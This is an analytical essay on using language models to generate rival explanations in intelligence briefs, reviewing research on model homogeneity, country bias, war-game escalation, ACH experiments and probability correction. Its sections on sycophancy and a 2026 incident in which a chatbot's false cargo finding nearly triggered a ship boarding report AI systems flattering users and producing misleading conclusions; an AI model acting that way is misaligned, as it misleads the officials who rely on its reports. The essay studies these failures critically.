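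The test can't separate readings that predict the same events. This matters little if the readings also call for the same response, but it matters more if they differ only in what they predict under a policy the government did not try. Recording the policy chosen in each dispute would at least let the agency compare the system's forecasts across cases in which governments chose differently.

Games can supply some of the missing answers about motive. In a simulation like Payne's, the software records which moves were accidents, so researchers can ask a model after each surprising move whether the opponent meant it, then check the answer against that record. They could also use human players who write down their aims and orders in sealed notes before each turn. This would test judgments of motive and control directly and in large numbers, although players don't face the fear or consequences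 that real leaders face.

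## Whether an AI's alternative readings are really different

A brief that sets rival explanations side by side, or gives each one an advocate, needs explanations that differ in substance. A language model asked for three readings of Khrushchev's second letter will always produce three, but they may not differ in this way. It might write that he wants better terms, that he is testing how much Washington will concede, and that he regards the missiles as bargaining chips. All three assume that Khrushchev is in control and willing to trade, so a president who read them would learn of only one possibility. Asking three companies' models may not help if they were trained on much the same text. Their agreement could then be mistaken for independent confirmation.

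### How alike the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that AI models give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues warn that mixing models may therefore add little variety.

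These scores make the models look more alike than they are, because two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity. It is unknown how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

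They also counted the ideas in 750 new answers to the request for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The answers contained 36 other images, most of which appeared only when a model offered several metaphors at once. A model asked for a list of alternatives may therefore produce ideas that its single answers never contain. Asking for originality had less effect. Across 12 topics, the most successful wordings raised the effective number of ideas from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

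Metaphors are a loose guide to intelligence assessments, where competent analysts should agree if the evidence is strong. Agreement on mistakes is more worrying. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. But the more accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when different companies had built them, so an agency that replaces old models with better ones may end up with less variety.

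### How training on preferences narrows the range

Training a language model on ratings can narrow the range of answers it gives. Raters usually compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

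Suppose a model starts out equally likely to explain Khrushchev's letter by hard-liners or by haggling, and 60% of raters prefer the paragraph about hard-liners because it makes a better story. Those are odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard method, training carried to its optimum multiplies the model's original odds by 1.5 raised to the power 1/*b*, where *b* is the weight of the penalty. If *b* is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The trained model would then give the hard-liner explanation 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters preferred the other one.

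Real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly, and developers can choose a stronger penalty. But there is some evidence that the problem is real. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 people's ratings of each answer and found that reward models matched the ratings less well where people disagreed. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's answers varied less than its training examples, and even less after preference training. Companies publish too little about their training to show how much of the similarity between their models comes from this.

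### Counting independent opinions

If several analysts estimate the same thing, such as the chance that Khrushchev will settle, averaging their estimates helps because some of their errors cancel. How much it helps depends on *r*, the average correlation between their errors. This is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. For *n* opinions:

effective number of independent opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

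The formula follows from the variance of an average, which measures how widely its errors spread. If each opinion has error variance *v*, the average of *n* opinions has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, and the average of *m* independent opinions has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Five models with *r* = 0.6 are therefore equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent opinions.

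| Number of models | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The calculation assumes that every opinion has the same error variance. If one model's error variance is 1, another's is 4 and their errors are unrelated, the formula gives a count of two independent opinions. But their average has an error variance of 1.25, so the leader would do better to use the first model alone.

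*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, so using different companies barely helped. When the models reasoned step by step, the average rose to 0.46. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

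Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on such tasks. That comparison favors people, since people also decided which answers were correct. It also treats people as interchangeable, which ignores any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

Forecasting is closer to the work a crisis requires. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. This probably overstates their dependence. If two forecasters both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are identical on every toss, so the correlation is 1.

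The formula also misses a constant bias that all the models share. Each of Spiro's three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Correlation measures how the models' errors vary together around each model's own average error, so a constant bias does not raise *r*. If five models each overestimated an opponent's hostility by 10 points on average, their combined estimate would also be 10 points too high on average, even if their errors were otherwise unrelated.

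The effective number helps a leader judge how much weight to give agreement. A leader can't use it to count the distinct readings in a list, because those readings are supposed to disagree. It is also hard to measure *r* for judgments of intent, since that takes a set of cases in which the opponent's real motives are known.

### When a name or a sentence changes the answer

A model's readings can also differ for bad reasons, such as which country the question names. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested this at CSIS with the company Scale AI in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about an "Actor A" and an "Actor B", and the researchers substituted real countries to make 66,473 questions. Seven models chose what the named country should do. All showed some bias by country, and they often recommended less escalation and intervention to China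 and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

The models were recommending actions, and a model that advises Russia to hold back does not necessarily expect Russia to do so. The scenarios also had no right answers. Still, a model whose advice changes when only the country's name changes may also interpret the same facts differently for different countries.

There is less evidence that the region matters. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations in which models played six unnamed countries in an air conflict. The same crisis was set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The setting did not significantly affect the number of strikes on civilian targets, but the choice of model did. Llama 3.1 ordered about 3.5 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 about 0.9.

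Region did affect the number of strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as ports. Gemini ordered 1.8 times as many in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and Llama 1.5 times as many in Eastern Europe. Each model had only ten simulations per region, so these differences justify further testing but don't establish a bias.

Models may also share a general outlook on world politics. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same decisions that groups of students faced in four simulated crises, including tensions over Taiwan and Greenland. The models matched the students' choices between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round and between 16% and 33% in the second. Part of this drop may come from the design, because the students discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas under the published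 instructions each model answers both rounds in a single reply.

All six models mostly justified their choices by citing stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and seldom by citing the defeat of a rival. If the same pattern carries over to assessments, a list of readings could include several in which the opponent is frightened or cautious and none in which it is ambitious. However, the finding depends on labels assigned by GPT-4o, and the most common label combined deterrence with de-escalation. Models have also escalated readily in other war games, including Payne's nuclear crises, so their approach seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

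A sentence or two in the instructions can be enough to change how much a model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used a 14-day war game in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries. They scored each country's actions for escalation.

| Change by the user | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
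| Ask the model to balance its aims against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |
| Reduce the randomness of the output almost to zero | 3.33 | 48% |

Elbaum and Panter present these as easy ways to make models safer, which is reasonable if the model is proposing actions. For judging an adversary, the same result is a problem, because an analyst could make a virtual opponent less than half as escalatory by adding a sentence, without learning anything about the real one. Reducing randomness also narrowed the range of scores from about 1–12 to about 1–5, so an office that adopts a low-randomness setting for consistency will see fewer alternatives.

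### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with what its user seems to believe. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. It also found that people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user over a correct one, so training on their preferences can make models sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too flattering. Later that year Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

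None of this research concerned foreign governments, but an official working on an assessment can reveal their own view to a model in many ways. They might ask "Why did the hard-liners overrule Khrushchev?", which assumes that the hard-liners did, or paste in a draft that says so. The model may still list other readings, but it can make them weak enough for the official to dismiss.

Sycophancy can also create false agreement within a government. Suppose the president's view is well known, and officials in five departments mention it when they question their AI assistants. If all five assistants agree with it, the president gets his own opinion back from five departments. Buying each department a different model would not prevent this, because the officials' questions would still mention the president's view.

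### Ways to get readings that differ

Developers can choose models whose errors differ. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best combination used four models. Grok 4 was the hardest to replace because, although it was only the third most accurate by itself, its forecasts differed more from the others. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues treat their sizes as rough.

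Simply averaging many models is less promising. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested 15 models on 94 questions whose answers became known after the models' training data ended. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Weights learned from 160 earlier questions improved the score to 0.241, and they were higher for models with unusual errors than for accurate ones. The models could not search for news, which partly explains the poor scores. Learning such weights also requires many questions with known answers, and few questions about motives have them.

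*Different source sets* go further, because the copies of a model then reason from different evidence. On 27 October, one copy could have received only Khrushchev's letters and another only the reports on the U-2. With the illustrative figures used earlier, the two copies would have favored different readings. This would have pointed the staff to the U-2 attack as the source of the disagreement, much as removing one item at a time from an ACH matrix does. None of the studies of mixed models varied the sources, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A copy can also be wrong because it lacked the decisive report, and someone still has to combine the evidence.

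*Swapping country names* tests whether a reading rests on the facts or on the country's name. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had missiles in Turkey, near the Soviet border. A staff could ask a model what the Soviet Union should conclude from those missiles, then what the United States should conclude from Soviet missiles in Cuba. If the model labels one deployment defensive and the other aggressive, it should be able to cite facts that justify the difference, such as the secrecy of the Cuban deployment. A difference does not prove bias, because a country's past behavior is also evidence of its intentions.

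Generating readings before the model sees the user's opinion directly guards against sycophancy. A staff member who has not joined the discussion would ask the model a standard question, such as "What could explain the change in terms?", and save the answer before any official writes to the model. This keeps the official's stated view out of the answer, but an opinion already present in the reports can still influence it. Elbaum and Panter's results also suggest that the standard question needs testing in several wordings.

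*Regional experts* can supply readings that a model rarely produces because of the text it was trained on. They should write their own lists before they see the model's, or they may only edit it. In October 1962, an expert on the Soviet military might have added that officers in Cuba could fire without orders. But experts' readings are not necessarily independent of a model's. Spiro found that before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters already leaned too high or too low on much the same subjects as models later did. The comparison covers only five subject areas, but it is consistent with models having learned some of their biases from people. Experts who have been consulting the same chatbot as everyone else add even less.

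### Checking that readings predict different events

The most practical way to test whether two readings differ is to compare what they predict. A staff that records predictions to score its readings can use the same predictions for this test. The table below repeats the earlier invented figures for 27 October and adds a near-duplicate of "bargaining".

| Event | Khrushchev wants a better price | Khrushchev is testing how much we will pay | Colleagues have overruled Khrushchev |
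|---|---|---|---|
| He makes a new concession in his own name | 60% | 55% | 15% |
| Soviet forces shoot down another American plane | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The first two readings are nearly the same. A new concession would raise the first from 50% to only 52% against the second (60 divided by 60 + 55), but from 50% to 80% against the third (60 divided by 60 + 15). A brief should merge the first two and use the space for another possibility, such as that Moscow is stalling.

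The staff should repeat the estimates for each policy under discussion. Two readings may predict the same events if the president waits but different ones if he bombs a missile site, and in that case the brief needs both.

A model that has written three readings can invent three sets of predictions to make them look distinct. A regional expert, or at least a fresh copy of a different model, should therefore estimate the figures without seeing the first model's. A second model is a weak check by itself. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

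## Whether laying out alternatives improves judgment

Presenting readings that really differ may not improve the judgment of a brief's author or reader. Only about half a dozen experiments have tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the procedure that scores each item of evidence against every hypothesis, and most found little or no benefit. Supporters long took its benefits for granted. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called it "a surprisingly effective, proven process". After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, a 2004 law required structured techniques in American intelligence work.

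### The explosion on the USS Iowa

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, asked 24 employees of a research company to explain the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa*. (The 2008 journal version lists Paul Lehner first.) A crewman might have rammed the gunpowder in too hard, friction might have caused a spark, or the gun captain might have planted a device. Investigators never settled the question, so each explanation had real evidence behind it.

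Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three explanations after each round. Half used ACH, rating each item against each explanation as they read it. The others rated the evidence only at the end. The researchers had arranged the items so that friction looked like the weakest explanation at first and, in the researchers' opinion, the strongest by the end. Participants who used ACH were not significantly more willing to give up the explanation they had first favored.

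The researchers measured confirmation bias by correlating how strongly people believed an explanation with how favorably they rated the next round of evidence for it. A correlation of 0 would mean that belief was unrelated to the later ratings.

| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience of intelligence analysis | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Some experience of intelligence analysis | 0.30 | 0.18 |
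| All | 0.28 | 0.36 |

ACH greatly reduced bias among people who had never worked as analysts. Those who had were less biased to begin with, and ACH made no significant difference to them. Each of the four smaller groups had only five or seven members, so these results are rough. Cheikes and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another.

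Participants usually recognized contrary evidence but gave it too little weight. A matrix containing only pluses and minuses would not show this mistake, because every sign could be correct even if the weighting was wrong.

### Fifty British analysts

The most informative trial used working analysts. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written work of 50 people at a British intelligence organization who had been in the job for 14 months on average. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to take a half-day's training in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and then use it. The other half worked however they liked and were trained afterwards. The researchers had published an analysis of the same people's probability estimates in 2018.

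The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also knew 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke, and what percentage of each tribe shared each trait. If the traits are independent, the correct answer by Bayes' rule is a 46% chance that he belonged to the second-largest tribe and a 31% chance that he belonged to the largest.

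| Measure | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 who could be checked |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation between how useful they rated each fact and how useful it was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

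The differences in the choice of tribe, the totals and the errors could be due to chance, but the other three differences are statistically significant. ACH made analysts much better at telling which facts distinguished the tribes, which is the main purpose of the matrix, but this did not lead to better answers. Among the analysts who used ACH, those who rated the facts well were hardly more accurate than those who rated them badly.

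One problem with Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is that it has no step for setting starting probabilities. An analyst following it on 27 October 1962 would not have to ask how often colleagues had overruled Soviet leaders before.

Another weakness is the scoring rule, which counts only the evidence against a hypothesis, at −1 for an inconsistent item and −2 for a highly inconsistent one. Analysts who agree about the evidence can still reach different rankings. Suppose three analysts agree that five reports count slightly against reading A and that three reports count more heavily against reading B. All three give A a total of −5. The first analyst scores each report against B as −2, for a total of −6, and ranks A first. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once, and gets a tie. The third reserves −2 for extreme cases, gives B a total of −3 and ranks B first.

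Most of the analysts seem to have distrusted the rule. Of the 25 who had learned it, only five followed it, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides.

The trial does not show that laying out the alternatives is useless, because both groups received all four hypotheses at the start, and 14 of the 25 untrained analysts drew a matrix like Heuer's without being told to. Dhami and colleagues therefore compared one prescribed procedure with the methods analysts chose for themselves, many of which were also structured.

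### Tests with less tidy evidence

Real intelligence seldom comes with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian university graduates to judge whether a gang member or a street artist was behind the graffiti in each of six cases. The evidence was a background check that made one answer "likely" or "highly likely" and claims from two informants whom the police had graded for reliability. Some participants saw a single slide about analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and used a form that converted their ratings into scores.

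These cases had no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether people's judgments were consistent. Participants had told them beforehand what probability they attached to each word and grade. ACH gave no advantage on any measure. With or without it, people changed their minds less than their own view of the evidence implied. Those who used ACH also tended to score evidence that was equally compatible with both answers as if it favored one.

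Karvetski and Mandel cite two other trials with similar results. Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH taught to British intelligence staff, using a scenario based on reporting about Iraqi weapons. That version did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which reports arrived. In the other trial, people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, and did so even more when the overlap was made obvious.

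Confirmation bias may also be less common than Heuer feared. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020) describes an experiment in which 191 law students investigated a suspect. Both those who had learned ACH and those who had only read about bias preferred questions that might clear the suspect. Only about a third of those who had learned ACH said they had used the matrix. Since neither group was biased, the experiment is weak evidence on whether ACH would help people who are.

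The layout of the matrix may matter more than the procedure. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) showed 161 students and staff at a British university the same evidence in three formats. People were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when each hypothesis had its own row, possibly because reading along a row keeps a single hypothesis in mind. Neither plain text nor the usual ACH layout, with hypotheses across the top, had this benefit. The side-by-side brief for 27 October also has its explanations across the top, and its author could simply swap the rows and columns.

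### Why a described reading seems more likely

The British analysts knew that the man belonged to exactly one tribe, yet the probabilities they gave the four tribes added up to far more than 100%. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had explained this kind of error in 1994 with *support theory*. They argued that people judge how likely an event is from its description, and that a detailed description brings more supporting evidence to mind than a vague one. In one of their studies, students estimated that 58% of deaths had natural causes. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three figures added up to 73%.

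The effect can be larger for political violence. David Mandel asked students for the probability of a terrorist attack, and asked separately about an attack by Al Qaeda and an attack by anyone else. On average, the two separate probabilities added up to 2.4 times the probability students gave for any terrorist attack.

In support theory, the judged probability of a reading is the support for it divided by the total of that support and the support for its alternative:

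judged probability = support for the reading / (support for the reading + support for "something else")

If people fully considered all the alternatives to each reading, the probabilities would add up to 100%. But they compare it with "something else", which is vague and brings little to mind. The table below applies the formula to four readings of Khrushchev's second letter, using invented support figures. In it, "something else" always has a support of 30, although the other three readings together have between 50 and 70.

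| Reading | Support | Judged probability | After dividing by the total | If compared with the others in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev is bargaining | 30 | 50% | 32% | 37.5% |
| Colleagues have overruled him | 20 | 40% | 26% | 25% |
| Moscow is stalling | 20 | 40% | 26% | 25% |
| Khrushchev will insist on Turkey | 10 | 25% | 16% | 12.5% |
| Total | 80 | 155% | 100% | 100% |

Every reading looks more probable than it should. For example, a leader who would take a precaution against a takeover in Moscow only if its probability were above 35% would act on the raw figure of 40% but not on the corrected figure of 26%.

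Dividing each probability by the total takes seconds and removes most of the error, though it leaves the strongest reading a little too low and the weakest a little too high. It doesn't help if the true explanation is missing from the list, because the four wrong ones then add up to 100%. A brief should therefore include a row for other explanations, and its author should remember that people tend to give that row too little probability.

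Philip Tetlock found the same problem when he tested scenario exercises on experts, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts judged broad possibilities, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada, and then imagined in detail how each might come about. The exercise raised their probabilities for many scenarios at once, so the totals rose well above 100%. It also made their forecasts less accurate. The experts most willing to consider several points of view inflated their estimates most. Those committed to one big idea changed their estimates less, because they found it easier to dismiss scenarios that did not fit it.

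This is a problem for anyone who wants a brief to argue each reading vividly. Five well-argued cases without probabilities could make all five seem likely to a president, who might then try to guard against all of them, even where precautions against one make another more dangerous.

### Making estimates consistent and combining them

The trial with British analysts also tested two corrections that a staff could apply after the analysts had finished. The first was to make each person's four probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%. Subtracting 5 points from each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This method produces the figures closest to the originals that add up to 100%. Dividing each figure by 1.2 is simpler, and gives about 17%, 25%, 33% and 25%.

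The researchers then averaged the corrected estimates of several analysts.

| Estimate | Average error in each probability |
|---|---|
| One analyst, uncorrected | 23 points |
| One analyst, after removing the excess equally | 15 points |
| One analyst, after dividing by the total | 13 points |
| All 50 analysts, corrected by the first method and averaged | 9 points |

Together, correcting and averaging removed 61% of the original error, and most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three analysts. No version of ACH has reduced error by nearly as much in a trial.

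The result is less impressive given that someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points, about the same as a single analyst after correction. Averaging also moves estimates toward the middle, so it reduced the error of randomly generated numbers about as much as it reduced the analysts' error. But it improved the ranking of the tribes only for the analysts, which shows that they had some knowledge to combine. All these figures come from one problem with one answer, and another problem might favor a different method.

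Evidence from real intelligence questions gives some support for averaging forecasts. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported in 2018 that a classified American prediction market, which combines many analysts' forecasts, was substantially more accurate than conventional assessments of the same questions. Forecasters in that market could see the group's estimate and revise their own, so averaging may not explain all of the added accuracy.

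Brief training in probability has also done better than training in ACH. Over four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a course of less than an hour on avoiding common biases. The course improved accuracy, measured by Brier scores, by 6 to 11%. This is stronger evidence than a puzzle about fictional tribes because the forecasters were predicting real events.

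### Sincere and assigned dissent

A reading can be given a probability only if somebody has thought of it, and dissenters are one source of new readings. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to produce more ideas, and more original ones, than every form of devil's advocacy they tried, including one in which the advocate was known to hold the view he was arguing. In related work, Nemeth found that an assigned dissenter could lead people to think up more arguments for what they already believed.

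*The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) found less bias in groups with mixed views than in groups whose members had started out in agreement. All of the groups used a shared version of ACH, so the method did not prevent the greater bias in the like-minded groups. This finding agrees with Alexander George's doubts about "domesticated" dissenters, and it gives a staff a reason to look for people who disagree before appointing someone to pretend to. The study had only nine groups of three students each.

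Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested a language model as a devil's advocate in groups making decisions after an AI system had given a recommendation. The model argued against the recommendation in some groups and against the majority's opinion in others. Challenging the recommendation was more promising. It helped groups rely on the AI system more appropriately, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, and participants did not feel they were working much harder.

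Nemeth measured how many good ideas a group had, and Chiang and colleagues measured how well a group used a machine's advice, so both results can be right. A model told to object may be a poor source of new readings but a useful check on another model's estimate. On 27 October, a brief giving a 65% chance that Moscow had ordered the attack on the U-2 could have included a second model's best argument against that figure.

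### Displays of evidence for and against

In a 2024 study, Thao Le, Tim Miller and their colleagues tested Miller's proposal for *evaluative AI*, in which software gives the evidence on each option without recommending one. Participants judged house prices with help from an AI system. Some saw the system's recommendation and an explanation, some saw only an explanation, and others saw the evidence for and against each possible answer.

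The evidence display led to more accurate decisions than either alternative, and people who used it were less likely to follow the system when it was wrong. However, they were slightly more likely than people who saw a recommendation to reject the system when it was right. A leader deciding whether to bomb a missile site would usually still be better off with the evidence display.

House prices are a favorable case, though. A system can learn from thousands of sales how much a large garden or a new roof adds to the price, so the weights it displays are well founded. No such record exists for the motives of Soviet leaders, so the weights in a display for Kennedy would have been guesses. If people trust a balanced display more than a recommendation, they could be slower to question the weights behind it.

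### Whether ACH would do better in real work

Defenders of ACH object that these experiments used short, artificial tasks, inexperienced people and very little training. They are largely right. The British analysts had half a day of instruction, and the Canadians had one slide. The *Iowa* experiment was done by email in two hours or less.

Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are harder, with missing, ambiguous and deceptive evidence, and that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a difficult one. That doesn't quite follow, because the tribe puzzle left out the difficulties that ACH is supposed to help with. Heuer designed ACH for people who have more reports than they can remember and who may have overlooked an explanation, but the puzzle had only 12 facts and supplied every hypothesis. One experiment did look at how many hypotheses people could think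 of. Its participants, 27 junior engineers, did not consistently do better with ACH than with two other techniques, but they were too few to settle the matter.

Defenders of ACH also argue that it leaves an "audit trail", a record of what the analyst considered, which others can check. In the British trial, this record was often misleading. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that contradicted their own matrix, and only one applied the scoring scale consistently. But the researchers could find these mistakes because the analysts had written everything down. They could make the same check for only 16 of the 25 analysts who had chosen their own methods. A supervisor with the matrices could have sent the nine contradictory assessments back before anyone else read them, which is an advantage even if ACH didn't help the analysts themselves.

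Software that did the scoring would remove some of the inconsistency, but that may not be enough, since the form in Karvetski and Mandel's trial converted ratings into scores automatically and ACH still gave no benefit. Replacing Heuer's scores with probabilities and Bayes' rule would fix more serious faults, because the analyst would have to give starting probabilities and could use evidence for a reading as well as against it. None of these trials tested that version, or one in which a language model filled in the cells.

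### Collecting estimates in a crisis

A crisis differs from all these experiments because the opponent may be lying, the advisers know one another and their leader, and a mistake can kill people. Whitesmith found that the possibility of deception influenced people's judgments of credibility more than anything else she studied, but most of the other tasks excluded that possibility. In the tribe puzzle, for example, the captive had taken a truth serum.

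The inflation of probabilities is the finding most likely to carry over to a crisis. It occurred even though analysts had plenty of time and gave all four figures one after another, which should have made the excess easy to notice. In a crisis, different people may estimate different readings hours apart, and nobody may add them up. The evidence on whether a matrix helps people find a missing explanation is much weaker. These trials cannot show whether one would have led Kennedy's advisers to consider that Soviet officers had fired deliberately without orders from Moscow.

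A staff could still use the corrections that worked. For example, before the evening meeting on 27 October, an aide could have asked three advisers to write down a probability for each of the main readings without consulting one another.

| Reading | First adviser | Second adviser | Third adviser | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev is bargaining | 50% | 60% | 30% | 34% |
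| Colleagues have overruled him | 70% | 40% | 60% | 39% |
| Moscow is stalling | 40% | 20% | 60% | 27% |
| Total | 160% | 120% | 150% | 100% |

The aide would divide each adviser's figures by that adviser's total and then average the results, which takes a few minutes by hand. The first adviser's 70% for "overruled" becomes 44%, and the group's average for it is 39%. An adviser who arrived convinced that hard-liners had taken over would learn that the group put the chance well below one half.

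Averaging would not have removed a shared assumption, such as that Moscow had ordered the attack on the U-2, so the aide could also have asked how likely that was. Answers of 80%, 90% and 85% would have given the president a specific claim to question, and nobody in the room had direct evidence for it.

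## What leaders and staffs do with a brief that shows doubt

After an aide has corrected and averaged the advisers' estimates, the result still has to reach the president. Other people may first shorten it or copy one sentence into their own reports, and the doubt can be lost. Even if the doubt reaches the president, it may not help. Designers of briefs assume that leaders can use doubt, whether the brief contains a probability, a table of explanations or a set of advocates. The evidence for this assumption comes from a few real decisions, two exercises and a number of experiments, most of them with people who were not leaders.

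### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The report was wrong, and it had been produced with the help of an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with the episode.

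Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) describes how an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the cargo included the components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. An extract from CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) says that officials examined the report more closely "only just before the planned operation".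 They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the boarding.

Schuler and The Maritime Executive both say that the analyst used AI for the formatting as well as the finding. Both took this from CNN, whose sources were anonymous, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying and that US Central Command did not immediately comment. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but this is a guess about how China would have responded.

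The chatbot's mistake was about cargo, and nobody had asked it what China wanted, so the episode is not evidence of how well models judge motives. It does show how doubts about a conclusion can get lost as it moves through a chain of command. While the conclusion was on the analyst's screen, at least one person knew that a chatbot had supplied it and that nobody had checked it. Once it was in the usual format, readers had no reason to treat it differently from a report that a trained analyst had built from several sources. If the chatbot did hedge its answer, that did not stop commanders from acting.

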